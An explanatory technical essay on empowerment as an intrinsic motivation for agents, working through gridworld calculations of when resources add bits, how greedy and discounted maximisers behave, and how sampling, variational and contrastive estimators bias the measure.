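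In the second experiment, the agent had a fixed sensor with 16 readings and an evolved set of moves, with up to four cells of movement in each direction per step. Its empowerment was the full 4 bits at the three starting points nearer the source and 2.81 bits at the three farther ones. With longer jumps, it was 4 bits at all six. Longer jumps therefore added 1.19 bits at the farther points and nothing at the nearer ones, where the sensor already limited empowerment.

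### The box and the maze

The box-pushing study by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv is a useful test case because it changes what the agent can do and what it can see separately. The agent moves on an infinite grid with the usual five actions and a horizon of 5 steps, and the grid contains one box. Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment at each cell around the box for every combination of a fixed or pushable box and a sensor that did or did not report the box's position. Their results, in bits, were:

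| | Agent senses only its own position | Agent also senses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.86 to 5.93 |
| Pushable box | 5.93 everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 |

A fixed box is an obstacle, so it can only reduce the number of cells the agent can reach, which is 61 on open ground. Empowerment is lowest when the agent stands next to the box, at 5.86 bits, or 58 cells. The agent can't enter the box's cell, and it can't reach the two farthest cells in a straight line behind the box in time because it has to walk around. Sensing the box adds no empowerment, because the agent's actions can't change the reading.

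A pushable box that the agent can see adds up to 1.86 bits of empowerment. The highest value corresponds to about 221 combinations of agent and box positions, compared with 61 positions for the agent alone. The box adds much less than an independent control with as many possible positions would, because the agent pushes it with the same moves that change its own position and must reach it first. Salge and colleagues stress that letting the agent see the box creates no new world states.

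When the agent is more than five cells from the box, the box has no effect on empowerment in any of the four cases. Klyubin and colleagues later noted that, as the horizon grows, empowerment jumps when an object the agent can manipulate comes within reach.

In the study of the 10 by 10 maze, only the agent's starting cell and horizon vary. Klyubin and colleagues reported these ranges over the 100 cells, and the last column shows roughly how many reachable cells they correspond to:

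| Horizon | Empowerment in bits | Reachable cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 to 2.32 | 2 to 5 |
| 2 | 1.58 to 3.70 | 3 to 13 |
| 5 | 3.46 to 5.52 | 11 to 46 |
| 10 | 4.50 to 6.41 | 23 to 85 |

At a horizon of 2 to 10 steps, a good position gives the agent about 2 bits more empowerment than a bad one, which is more than the box adds. The difference disappears once the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach every cell from every other. Klyubin and colleagues also found that cells with a short average walking distance to all the others tended to have high ten-step empowerment. This relation is plausible in a maze with similar walls throughout, but it needn't hold when a very different region lies just beyond the horizon. Salge and colleagues report that it did not hold in a later box-pushing study when the box was too far away.

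### Resources that add nothing, and resources that subtract

Some things people would call resources don't change the number of distinguishable outcomes. A duplicate key adds none if the agent can't lose the first key and doesn't count its keys. A switch that controls a light in a sealed room adds none either, because the agent never sees the result. Klyubin and colleagues describe a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any effect, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even though the surgeon can see it.

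An ability doesn't have to be useful to increase empowerment. In the same paper, Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent that lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash of light and see it. Being able to do this raises its empowerment, whether or not the flash is useful. The switches that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues analyse also count in full, although they have no bearing on any of the person's possible goals.

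An analyst can also mistake something that merely changes for something the agent controls. Tsiokos gives two checks. In the first, the world keeps changing but the agent has only one available action, so its empowerment is 0 bits at every horizon. In the second, an external schedule determines the next state. Treating the schedule as the agent's action gives 1 bit, but correctly treating it as part of the environment gives 0. It would be the same mistake to credit a company with control over interest rates because its fortunes follow them.

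A resource can reduce empowerment if it comes with a burden that the agent cannot avoid. Suppose the key is so heavy that the agent needs two steps to move one cell, and it can't put the key down. In 23 steps it can move 11 cells, so from cell 8 it can reach cells 0 to 19, which is 20 cells, or 4.32 bits. That is 0.68 bits less than the 5 bits an ordinary key would give, but still more than the agent would have with no key.

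With less time, the heavy key reduces empowerment. At a horizon of 8 steps, the agent can reach 16 cells without the key but only 9 with it, from cell 4 to cell 12, so its empowerment falls from 4 bits to 3.17. The two are almost equal at 15 steps, when the agent with the heavy key can reach 15 cells. From 16 steps, the agent with the heavy key has more empowerment, until the horizon is long enough for the unburdened agent to fetch an ordinary key. If the agent could drop the heavy key instantly and without penalty, holding it could never be worse than being without it.

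Predators are an extreme case of something in the environment that reduces an agent's empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling death as a state in which every action has the same effect, so empowerment there is zero.

### Budgets as limits on action sequences

Money, fuel and energy determine which sequences of actions the agent can carry out, but don't add states directly. To account for them, remove every sequence that costs more than the budget, then compute empowerment from the rest. Tsiokos calls the result "feasible empowerment" and compares each sequence's total cost with the starting budget. He notes that this rule can be too strict or too loose if the agent gains resources along the way or if costs depend on what happens.

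Suppose each move in the corridor uses one unit of fuel, staying put uses none, and the agent starts in cell 8 with the key and 23 steps. With no fuel it has 0 bits of empowerment. With four units it can reach 9 cells, or 3.17 bits. Eight units give 17 cells and 4.09 bits, and sixteen give 25 cells and 4.64 bits. With 23 units it can reach all 32 cells, or 5 bits, and more fuel adds nothing because the agent has no steps left in which to use it. From four units on, each doubling of the fuel adds less empowerment than the one before.

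With four units of fuel, the agent can finish in any of 9 cells, and it can also choose how much fuel to waste by walking back and forth. A visible fuel gauge therefore raises the count to 15 possible combinations of position and remaining fuel, or 3.91 bits. Fuel limits the agent's actions, but the agent also controls how much is left.

What the budget can buy matters more than its size. Take 15 coins, with the number remaining out of the agent's sight. If the agent can spend each coin on flipping one of 15 different switches and has enough time, the coins give it 15 bits. The gains arrive very unevenly:

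| Coins | Settings the agent can produce | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 576 | 9.17 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 14.00 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 15.00 |

The first coin adds 4 bits of empowerment, and the last eight together add 1 bit. This calculation supports the idea that money in the bank increases a person's options, but only to the extent that spending it leads to results the person can distinguish. Another coin adds nothing for someone who can already afford everything they could buy within the horizon, unless the balance itself is part of what they observe.

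Budgets can also determine whether an agent can keep itself in working order. In a further experiment, Tsiokos varied how often the simulated agent was damaged and how much a repair cost. Median two-step empowerment ranged from 0 to 2.32 bits across the settings. In some settings, the agent had no state from which it could be certain of staying both solvent and repaired. Tsiokos assigned these settings a value of 0 by convention, so those zeros don't show that the agent's actions had no effect.

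In continuous worlds, the limit on the agent's power is a budget of the same kind.

### Growth in open-ended worlds

An infinite world doesn't give an agent infinite empowerment. If the corridor had no walls or doors and went on forever in both directions, the agent could reach any of 47 cells in 23 steps, which gives it 5.55 bits of empowerment.

The number of possible action sequences sets a more general limit. With three actions and 23 steps there are 3²³ sequences, so empowerment cannot exceed 23 × log₂ 3, or about 36.5 bits, however large the world is and whatever it contains. A tool that gives the agent a fourth action at every step raises this limit to 46 bits. For empowerment to grow without limit, the number of available action sequences must keep growing, through a longer horizon or more actions per step. Greater speed counts as more actions if it lets the agent choose among more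 distances at each step. The number of possible sensor readings must also keep growing, because an agent with only 16 possible readings can never have more than 4 bits of empowerment.

How fast empowerment grows with the horizon depends on the world. In the endless corridor, doubling the horizon roughly doubles the number of cells the agent can reach and adds about 1 bit, compared with about 2 bits in the open grid. Doubling the corridor agent's speed also adds about 1 bit, if it can choose any distance up to its new maximum. Empowerment grows fastest when every action leaves its own lasting, visible mark. An agent that writes a 0 or a 1 on a tape at each step and can read the whole tape at the end has 23 bits of empowerment over 23 steps and 46 bits over 46 steps.

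With noise, a longer horizon may not help. In one version of the ring world, Tsiokos found a median of 1.05 bits at one step, 1.12 at two and 1.07 at five. Errors accumulate over longer sequences, and in that experiment every step also drew on the starting budget. When he changed the rules so that the effect of a move depended on when the agent made it, the one-step value stayed the same but the two-step value rose to 1.66 bits. The order of the moves now affected where the agent ended up, which gave it more ways to use the same two actions.

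In any deterministic world, each extra bit of empowerment requires twice as many distinguishable outcomes, so ten extra bits require 1,024 times as many. How hard that is depends on whether the agent adds places one by one or gains independent controls, whose settings multiply. In the endless corridor, gaining ten bits by walking would require a horizon of about 24,000 steps. Ten independent lamps that the agent could set as it walked would add the same ten bits within the original 23-step horizon.

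## Whether an agent that maximises empowerment will fetch the resource

At a horizon of 23 steps, an agent in cell 8 has 1 bit more empowerment with the key than without it. But the agent can't switch directly from one situation to the other, because the key is eight steps away. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) measures a key's value by the "empowerment gain" between a gridworld where the agent has the key and one where it doesn't, and notes that an agent can make this judgement without planning how to get anything. Whether the agent then fetches the key depends on the states along the way and on the rule it uses to choose its actions.

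### What a single step can add

Suppose an action takes the agent from state s to state s′ with certainty. Then, for any horizon H,

E_H(s′) ≤ E_{H+1}(s)

The proof is that anything the agent can reach from s′ in H steps, it can also reach from s in H + 1 steps, by taking the action that leads from s to s′ and then the same H actions. Noise after the first step doesn't change the result, because the agent in s can copy any way of choosing actions that is available in s′ and get the same mutual information.

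Applying the inequality k times shows that empowerment after k steps is at most the agent's initial empowerment over a horizon k steps longer. In the corridor, the two are equal. Fetching the key and returning to cell 8 takes 16 steps, after which the agent can reach 32 cells in 23 steps. Before it set out, it could already reach the same 32 cells in 39 steps, so fetching the key brings them within a shorter horizon but doesn't add any new ones.

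The inequality also gives a quick way to show that an agent is stuck. If extending the horizon by one step would not increase the empowerment of the current state, then no state the agent can move to with certainty has higher empowerment. The converse does not hold. In an open grid, an extra step always brings more cells within reach, but every cell has the same empowerment, so the agent still has no reason to move.

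The inequality can fail when the first step is random. In the example of the red and blue rooms, an agent that starts outside and commits to its actions in advance has 0 bits of empowerment over two steps, but once it is inside either room it has 1 bit over one step. A lottery winner can also end up with more empowerment than they had at any horizon before the draw. The inequality applies to actual empowerment, not the agent's estimate of it. If the agent's model of the corridor left out the key, its estimate would jump when it discovered the key, even though its real options had not changed.

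### The walk to the key

These are calculations for a horizon of 23 steps, with an agent that observes only its position:

| Cell | Has the key | Reachable cells | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | no | 16 | 4.00 |
| 8 | no | 16 | 4.00 |
| 7 | no | 17 | 4.09 |
| 4 | no | 20 | 4.32 |
| 1 | no | 23 | 4.52 |
| 0 | yes | 24 | 4.58 |
| 4 | yes | 28 | 4.81 |
| 8 | yes | 32 | 5.00 |

From cell 8, each step towards the key adds one reachable cell, because it leaves one more step for the walk beyond the door. The count keeps rising on the way back, because cell 0 is a poor place to use the key from. The step on which the agent picks up the key adds only 0.06 bits.

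A greedy empowerment maximiser, which looks only one step ahead, goes left from cell 8, collects the key, walks back to cell 8 and stops there. From cell 9 it doesn't move, because cells 8, 9 and 10 all score 4 bits and the better cell is two steps to the left.

The agent's behaviour on such a plateau depends on how it breaks ties. If it chooses at random among equally good actions, it wanders until it reaches cell 8, which takes 21 steps on average from cell 9 and 84 from cell 15. From cell 8 it goes straight to the key. An agent that stays put when actions tie never reaches the key.

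The horizon matters just as much. For a greedy agent that starts in cell 8 without the key and stays put in a tie, the outcomes are:

| Horizon | What the greedy agent does |
|---|---|
| up to 22 | stays in cell 8 |
| 23 to 31 | fetches the key |
| 32 to 38 | walks towards the key but stops before reaching it |
| 39 or more | stays in cell 8 |

With a horizon of 32 steps, the agent stops in cell 1, next to the key. From there it has time to collect the key and still walk to the far end, so it can already reach all 32 cells, and picking up the key would not add any.

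Having the key is valuable in cell 8 at horizons from 8 to 38 steps, which doesn't match this table. At 15 steps the key is worth 0.58 bits, but the greedy agent doesn't move. At 35 steps it is worth 0.19 bits, and the agent stops in cell 4.

We can therefore learn little from a successful experiment unless we know how the experimenters chose the horizon. In the control tasks of Jung and colleagues, a greedy agent swung a pendulum upright and balanced it there indefinitely without being given that goal. For each experiment, they had informally determined the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect. This was a sensible way to save computation, but the results don't show how often an arbitrary horizon would have worked.

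The pendulum also has an advantage over the corridor agent, because a moving pendulum can't hold its position. An agent in a maze can stay where it is, so Salge and colleagues expect one that chooses greedily to climb to a local peak of empowerment and remain there. In their simulation, the pendulum sometimes had to pass through states of lower empowerment before reaching higher ones. They leave open which kinds of system let greedy choice find the best states overall.

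A greedy agent can still use a resource in fairly elaborate ways when every step raises its empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes an agent in a three-dimensional world of movable blocks. The agent looked one step ahead and compared states by their 15-step empowerment. In one experiment it picked up a block and used it to bridge a stream of lava. It did not need to plan the bridge, because taking the block and placing it each raised its empowerment. The study estimated empowerment from a random sample of action sequences, and the randomness this added to the agent's decisions helped in some cases. Random tie-breaking also helps the agent in cell 9.

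### Why a very long horizon removes the incentive

One might expect an agent with a longer horizon to be keener on resources, since it has more time to use them. In a deterministic world the opposite is eventually true. If the world is finite and the agent can always stay put, the reachable set of each state grows with the horizon until it can't grow any more. Beyond that point an extra step of horizon changes nothing, so the inequality becomes

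E(s′) ≤ E(s)

No action can then raise empowerment. It can only keep it the same or lower it.

In a fully reversible world, the agent can also get back from s′ to s, so the inequality holds in both directions and the two states have equal empowerment. That is why every cell of the maze scored the same at 100 steps. In the corridor, every cell scores 5 bits, with or without the key, at 46 steps or more, because an agent in cell 15 needs 46 steps to fetch the key and walk to cell 31. Salge and colleagues call this flattening the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which a being that can do everything from anywhere has no reason to prefer one situation to another.

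A long-horizon agent avoids irreversible steps that close off outcomes, and acquiring a resource can be such a step. Suppose the corridor agent sees whether it is carrying the key and can't put it down. Before it picks up the key, it can eventually end in any of 15 cells without the key or any of 32 cells with it, which makes 47 outcomes, or 5.55 bits. Afterwards, only the 32 outcomes with the key remain, or 5 bits. An empowerment maximiser with a long enough horizon would therefore leave the key where it is.

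A long horizon does give the agent a reason to act when waiting would reduce its empowerment. Suppose the agent again observes only its position, and somebody will remove the key from cell 0 after step 20. If the agent does nothing, its empowerment falls from 5 bits to 4 once it is too late to reach the key. From cell 8 it can wait for 12 steps before it has to leave. It fetches the key to keep options that it already had. The same would apply if a rival were on its way to the key, or if the key were rusting. So whether a far-sighted agent acquires a resource depends heavily on whether the resource would otherwise become unavailable.

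### Adding up empowerment over time

The greedy agent in cell 9 fails because it considers only the next state. The more far-sighted kind of maximiser goes by the discounted sum instead:

E(s₀) + γ E(s₁) + γ² E(s₂) + …

Here γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later states count. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) describes an agent of this general kind, which treats empowerment as the value of a state and uses a planning algorithm to choose its actions.

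The rule involves two horizons. The first is the number of steps over which we measure each state's empowerment, and the second, set by γ, is how far ahead the agent plans. An agent that plans ahead can be drawn to a resource well beyond the first horizon, because it takes into account the scores of states it will reach later. Mohamed and Rezende remark that their agent is "curious" only about what it can reach within the first horizon, but this is true just of the score of any single state.

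In the corridor at 23 steps, this agent fetches the key whether it starts in cell 9 or in any other cell on the near side of the door. During the trip, its empowerment never falls below the 4 bits it would have by staying, so any positive discount rate is enough to make the trip worthwhile. Delay alone never makes the trip a bad choice, because it makes the gain smaller but not negative.

Delay matters once the trip has a cost. Suppose staying gives the agent E₀ bits at every step, the trip lasts k steps at a lower level E_trip, and the agent has E₁ bits at every step afterwards. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that it should go if

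γᵏ (E₁ − E₀) > (1 − γᵏ)(E₀ − E_trip)

The left side is the gain after the trip, and the right side is the loss during it. If the trip takes 10 steps and lowers empowerment by 2 bits at each step, a lasting gain of 1 bit outweighs the loss only if γ is above about 0.96.

At shorter horizons, fetching the key in the corridor temporarily lowers empowerment. Over 8 steps, the agent can reach 16 cells from its start in cell 8. The count falls to 9 when it picks up the key, because the end wall is so close, and rises to 17 when it returns. Empowerment therefore drops by as much as 0.83 bits during the trip, for a permanent gain of 0.09 bits. If empowerment is summed over every step, with discounting, the agent should go only if γ is above about 0.985, so it fetches the key at 0.99 but not at 0.95. The greedy agent would refuse at any γ, because it never accepts a fall in empowerment that it can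 avoid by staying put.

Planning ahead doesn't help when the state scores don't reflect the key. With a horizon of 7 steps, no cell scores more than 15 with or without the key, so an agent in cell 8 gains nothing by fetching it, however patient it is. With a horizon of 39 steps, cell 8 already has the maximum of 5 bits.

Neither rule directly penalises effort or the use of supplies. If a trip uses up fuel that the agent will never need, the loss doesn't count against the trip under either rule, provided the agent doesn't observe its fuel gauge. If the agent does need the fuel later, losing it shrinks the agent's reachable set.

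Risk needs one more decision, because a risky action leads to several possible states. Salge and colleagues recommend the most straightforward approach, which is to average the empowerment of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. They also point out that this is a choice: the average empowerment of several states isn't the same as the empowerment of the averaged dynamics. Suppose an action takes the agent from 4 bits to 5, but destroys it with probability q. A destroyed agent has 0 bits, so the action raises the average if

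5(1 − q) > 4

which means a risk below 20%. The threshold depends on how much the agent already has. For the same 1-bit gain, an agent with 1 bit would accept a risk of up to 50%, and an agent with 9 bits only up to 10%. The discounted rule gives the same thresholds if both outcomes are permanent, because every later step repeats the comparison.

### Experiments with a key and a doorway

In *The Geometry of Empowerment* (October 2026), Ji and colleagues tested the discounted rule on a task very similar to the corridor. The world is a 5 by 5 grid with walls that form a hallway. The agent starts at the bottom of the hallway, and a key lies at the top. The agent needs the key to enter certain parts of the grid. It can move in four directions, stay in place, and pick up or put down the key at the top of the hallway, and its actions never fail.

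Ji and colleagues first estimated the empowerment of every state, with and without the key. They then used Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, to find the behaviour with the largest discounted sum of empowerment. The discount rate was 0.99, both for this sum and for the random stopping time at which they measured the agent's influence. The trained agent picked up the key and then went to the centre of the grid, so the most empowered state was being at the centre with the key. In a similar grid without a key, the agent moved to the centre and stayed there.

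This is the most direct evidence that an empowerment maximiser will fetch a tool it has no immediate use for, but the conditions were favourable. The agent started only four squares from the key, and a discount rate of 0.99 puts the average stopping time 99 steps ahead. Nothing threatened the agent on the way, and it could put the key down again, so picking it up did not remove any options. The corridor calculations suggest that a lower discount rate or a harder trip could change the result, but the experiment used only one setting.

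The random stopping time explains why the agent moved at all, even though a long horizon in a reversible world should make all states equal. The process may stop early, so time spent fetching the key always reduces the agent's influence a little. The differences between states shrink as the discount rate approaches 1, but the agent can still learn from them at 0.99.

In a second set of experiments, Ji and colleagues studied position instead of tools. They divided 8-by-8 grids with walls that had narrow openings, and mapped the empowerment of each square at discount rates of 0.5 and 0.95, which correspond to average stopping times of 1 and 19 steps ahead. With the short horizon, empowerment was highest at the opening in one layout and in the middle of each side in the other. With the long horizon, it was highest around the opening, wherever that was. In a grid without walls, it is highest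 at the centre.

An agent in a doorway can get to either side quickly, so its choice of direction makes a large difference to where it will soon be. So for an agent with a long enough horizon, a doorway is worth occupying for its own sake. But these grids contained only one agent, so we can't tell from the maps whether it would try to keep others out.

### Maximising the influence actually exerted

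By contrast, an agent that maximises effective empowerment from cell 8 with 23 steps actually walks to each of the 16 reachable cells equally often. If it takes direct routes, it picks up the key only when its destination is cell 0, which happens in one run out of 16. With 39 steps it can reach 32 cells, and it needs to pick up the key for the 16 beyond the door. It also picks up the key when it goes to cell 0, so it fetches the key in 17 runs out of 32, slightly more than half, and uses it in 16 of those.

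Delay has no effect on this agent unless it puts a destination out of reach, and penalties along the way matter only if they reduce the number of distinguishable outcomes. If the corridor also had a pit that the agent could never escape, and the agent could observe that it had fallen in, the pit would be a 17th distinguishable outcome and the agent should end up there in one run out of 17. The effective rule gives no weight to what the agent could do after observing the outcome. An agent that maximises potential empowerment would avoid the pit, because it would have 0 bits of empowerment there for ever.

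### The agent that shuttled between food and the middle of the room

A comparison from outside the empowerment literature shows how limited greedy behaviour can look. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2022) uses a world of four connected rooms, each with a food source in one corner. An agent could stay still or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares. Every step used one unit of energy, food replenished it, and an agent that ran out died.

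The empowerment agent started in the middle of a room with 30 units of energy. At each step it moved to the neighbouring state with the highest five-step empowerment, breaking ties at random. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues chose five steps so that the agent could see far enough ahead to consider entering other rooms. It preferred the middle of the room, where it could reach the most squares, and went to the food when its energy was low. It alternated between these two places and visited only a small part of the world.

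They compared it with an agent built on their own principle, which maximises the discounted sum of the entropy of its actions. Such an agent tends to vary its actions and stay in situations where it can keep doing so. It stored up energy and entered all four rooms. It also visited every square, except when each meal provided little energy. It too treated food as a means, mostly ignoring it when its energy store was large and eating much more often when the store was small.

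Both agents therefore acquired the resource that kept their options open, although neither was rewarded for eating. The empowerment agent took what it needed to remain in a good position and then stayed near that position, much as the corridor agent returns to cell 8 with the key and stops. The other agent used its energy to travel.

It is harder to say how much of this contrast is due to empowerment itself, because the agents differed in both objective and planning horizon. The empowerment agent scored states by its potential influence and looked one step ahead, while the other scored them by the variety of its own actions and planned over its whole discounted future. An agent that maximised the discounted sum of empowerment would have separated the two effects. It might have moved to another room if a better position lay there, but it would have had no reason to keep moving once it had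 found the best one.

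## Estimating empowerment when states cannot be counted, and what experiments found

The worlds so far had few enough states to count. Salge and Polani (2013), in *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation*, gave an early description of the block world in which an agent later bridged a stream of lava. They noted that an exact 15-step calculation there requires checking 12¹⁵ (about 15 quadrillion) action sequences. When the state is a camera image or a web page, nobody can even list the possible states. Researchers then estimate empowerment from samples, and whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on the method.

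### Sampling action sequences

Salge and colleagues used the simplest method in their 2014 block-world study. They drew m random action sequences, ran each through a model of the world, counted the distinct final states and took the logarithm. In a deterministic world, every state counted this way is reachable, but some reachable states may be missed, so the estimate is never above the true value. It also can't exceed log₂ m, because m sequences end in at most m different states.

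The size of the error depends on how rarely random sequences reach the hardest states. If a random sequence ends in state s with probability p(s), the expected number of states found is

N − Σ (1 − p(s))ᵐ, summed over the N reachable states

Salge and colleagues compared this formula with simulations of ten reachable states, where the true value is 3.32 bits. When all ten are equally likely, 50 samples give an estimate very close to this. When one state has a probability of 91% and the other nine have 1% each, the formula predicts that 50 samples will include only 4.6 states, which gives an estimate of about 2.2 bits.

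The same error would distort the estimated value of the corridor key. With the key and 23 steps, the agent in cell 8 can reach 32 cells, but only one of its 94 billion action sequences ends in cell 31. By my calculation from the random-walk probabilities, 1,000 random sequences would find about 21 cells, or 4.4 bits. Without the key, they would almost certainly find all 16 reachable cells and give the correct 4 bits. The key would therefore seem to add 0.4 bits instead of 1. In other worlds, the estimated gain from a resource could be too high if the states available without it were the harder ones to find, so the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound.

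This method also fails in noisy worlds, because a new final state may be due to chance. For the agent that falls through a trapdoor into a random cell, a large sample would include all 32 cells and give an estimate of 5 bits, although the agent's true empowerment is 0.

### Variational lower bounds

For noisy worlds and large observations, a common approach is to train a decoder, a model that sees the final state and guesses which action the agent took. Let q(a | s) be the probability that the decoder gives to action a after seeing state s. Then

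I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(A | S)]

where E is the average over the agent's runs. Training adjusts the decoder, and usually also the agent's action probabilities, to make the right side as large as possible. Mohamed and Rezende used a bound of this kind for their planning agent, and Gregor and colleagues used one for learned skills.

The bound follows from the formula I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S). The average of log₂ q(A | S) equals −H(A | S) when the decoder q has the correct probabilities, and is lower for any other decoder.

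The earlier agent has four actions, two of which lead to the same outcome. If it chooses each action equally often, a perfect decoder gives the true mutual information of 1.5 bits. If the decoder instead assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to the two possible actions after seeing the shared outcome, the bound falls to 1.13 bits. This is below the agent's empowerment of 1.58 bits because the decoder is imperfect and the agent isn't using the best action probabilities.

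The guarantee applies to the average over all possible runs. If we estimate that average from the runs used to train the decoder, the estimate can be too high because the decoder may have memorised them. Using fresh runs removes this bias, although a small sample can still give an estimate that is too high by chance.

Some fast approximations are biased upward. Karl and colleagues model the results of each action as a bell curve, and the results of all actions together as another single bell curve. A bell curve has the most entropy of any distribution with the same variance, so the second step can only raise the estimate of H(S). In an extreme case where two actions lead to points 20 noise standard deviations apart, the approximation gives 3.3 bits, although the true information is at most 1 bit.

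Karl and colleagues also restrict the action probabilities to a bell curve, which can make the result lower than the capacity. Overall, the estimate can therefore be too high or too low. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum and found the highest empowerment when it was upright and still. This is evidence that the method ranks those states sensibly, but not that its values in bits are accurate.

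### Contrastive estimates and their ceiling

A contrastive estimator learns to match actions with their results. Take K runs, where run i has action sequence aᵢ and final state sᵢ. The method trains a scoring function f(a, s) to give high scores to pairs that belong together. The standard version, InfoNCE, maximises the average over the K runs of

log₂ [ exp f(aᵢ, sᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ exp f(aᵢ, sⱼ) ) ]

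The fraction is the score of the correct pair divided by the average score for all K final states. Its expected logarithm can't exceed the true mutual information, so InfoNCE is also a lower bound.

The estimate also cannot exceed log₂ K, whatever the scoring function or the world. The sum in the denominator includes the correct pair, and all its other terms are positive, so the denominator is at least 1/K times the numerator. The fraction is therefore at most K, and its logarithm is at most log₂ K.

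The ceiling can look like a limit on the agent's options. These are calculations for the open grid with K = 256, supposing that the agent ends in every reachable cell equally often and that the scoring function is as good as possible:

| Horizon | Reachable cells | Empowerment in bits | Expected InfoNCE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 5.93 | 5.75 |
| 10 | 221 | 7.79 | 7.07 |
| 20 | 841 | 9.72 | 7.71 |
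| 50 | 5,101 | 12.32 | 7.95 |

The true value keeps growing, but the estimate levels off just below 8 bits. The estimate is already too low at 10 steps, because some of the other 255 runs end in the same cell by chance and the scoring function can't distinguish them from the correct one.

Repeating the measurement with a larger K shows whether the ceiling is causing the plateau. If it is, the estimate will rise by up to 1 bit each time K doubles. If the agent has no more options, the estimate will hardly change. More training data with the same K won't raise the ceiling. Measuring 20 bits this way would require comparing at least a million final states at once.

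### Why most skill-learning methods measure effective empowerment

A typical skill-learning method gives the agent a random label at the start of each run and rewards it when the label can be inferred from the final state. The agent learns a different behaviour for each label. The information between the label and the final state is effective empowerment, because it depends on the behaviours the agent has learned so far. Ji and colleagues point out that some papers on these methods mention empowerment but optimise only the effective kind, and say they know of no earlier method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in high-dimensional continuous worlds.

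An agent that maximises potential empowerment needs the best possible set of skills for every state it might move to. But its data come from its present skills, usually starting from one fixed state, so even perfect training would find the best set only for that state. Ji and colleagues show that choosing the skill labels uniformly is not an obstacle, because several labels can share one behaviour. *Scaling Empowered Agents* trains a separate travelling policy to try to solve the rest of the problem.

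This distinction matters when a graph shows empowerment rising during training. If an agent in cell 8 of the corridor first learns to walk to four different cells, and later to all 16, its effective empowerment rises from 2 bits to 4, although the corridor offers no more options than before.

### A world that the agent rebuilds

In a small world, empowerment can be calculated without sampling. Jung and colleagues calculated it as a true channel capacity in a simulated taxi world, without training the taxi to maximise it. A waiting passenger raises three-step empowerment at the pick-up point and at places up to two steps away, because from there the taxi has time to reach the passenger and use the pick-up action, which otherwise has no effect.

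The agent in the 2014 block world was a greedy empowerment maximiser. It scored each possible next state by sampling 1,000 random action sequences and counting only its own distinct final locations. Because the world was deterministic, this count gave an estimate of channel capacity that could be too low but not too high.

Salge and colleagues compared three agents with different bodies in a world of 3 by 3 by 8 blocks, where earth filled the lowest five layers. One could climb one block at a time, one couldn't climb, and one could fly. Each performed 1,000 actions.

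The climbing agent dug down and used the blocks to build a staircase to the upper layers. In a typical run, its estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700. The flying agent cleared a shaft through the middle, because earth only got in its way. The agent that couldn't climb usually stayed where it was, because digging down would have reduced its options by leaving it unable to come back up.

This world has 72 locations, so building could never raise empowerment above log₂ 72, or 6.17 bits. A staircase can bring more locations within 15 steps and make locations easier for random sequences to find. Both effects raise the estimate, but only the first raises true empowerment. Salge and colleagues think the bias toward easily found locations may be useful, because an agent with several routes to a place is less likely to lose access to it. However, this bias makes the rising curve weaker evidence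 that more locations became reachable.

In another experiment, lava spread across a world of 8 by 3 by 7 blocks. At first, the states the agent could move to had similar estimates, between 55 and 65 locations, so sampling error strongly affected its choices. As the lava came closer, these estimates differed more. Most agents placed a block at lava level and stood on it. Others dug a covered cave and extended it underground, and some stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials.

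Salge and colleagues show typical runs instead of average results. Their experiments are good evidence that a greedy empowerment maximiser can reshape its surroundings in useful ways, but they don't establish how common this would be across different worlds.

### Crafting and exploration in two games

The agents in the block world and the 2026 key experiment were maximising empowerment. In studies of people playing games, researchers calculate a score afterwards and check whether it matches what the players did.

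*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) studied people playing Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to create new ones. According to the summary of that study in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), people appeared to maximise empowerment by preferring actions that gave them more possible actions later.

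"Empowerment" has a different meaning here. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), which uses the same game, describes it as an element's potential to produce new elements when combined with others. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only 1. Brändle and colleagues predicted these values with a neural network.

This score belongs to an element and doesn't depend on a horizon or on what else the player holds, so it isn't a channel capacity. If a player has every possible partner for "human", knows all the recipes and makes one combination with it, the result is one of 83 new elements or a failure. Those 84 outcomes give a capacity of 6.39 bits. Under the same conditions, "alien" has two outcomes, or 1 bit. A player without the right partners might get nothing new from either element in one step. The study supports the idea that people value things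 that lead to more things, but its scores don't measure how many bits of empowerment the players gained.

Lidayan and colleagues used measured transitions instead, in a simplified version of Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. Players collect materials, make tools and try to stay alive. They analyzed data from 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 or older, who played for up to 20 minutes without being given a goal or seeing a score.

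The study also included four groups of 13 artificial agents. One group acted at random, and the other three learned from rewards for novelty, for visiting varied states, or for staying alive and reaching achievements in the game. None learned to maximise empowerment.

For each player, Lidayan and colleagues counted which actions had led to which next states. They left out simple movements and grouped similar states by what the player faced, what they carried and any improvement in their condition. They then used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to calculate each state's one-step channel capacity and added them up.

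The total isn't the capacity of any single channel, and it can grow just because the player visits more states, even if the environment stays the same. In the corridor without the key, one-step empowerment is 1.58 bits in each of the 14 middle cells and 1 bit at each end. A player who visits every cell reaches a total of 24.2 bits, although 23-step empowerment from cell 8 is only 4 bits.

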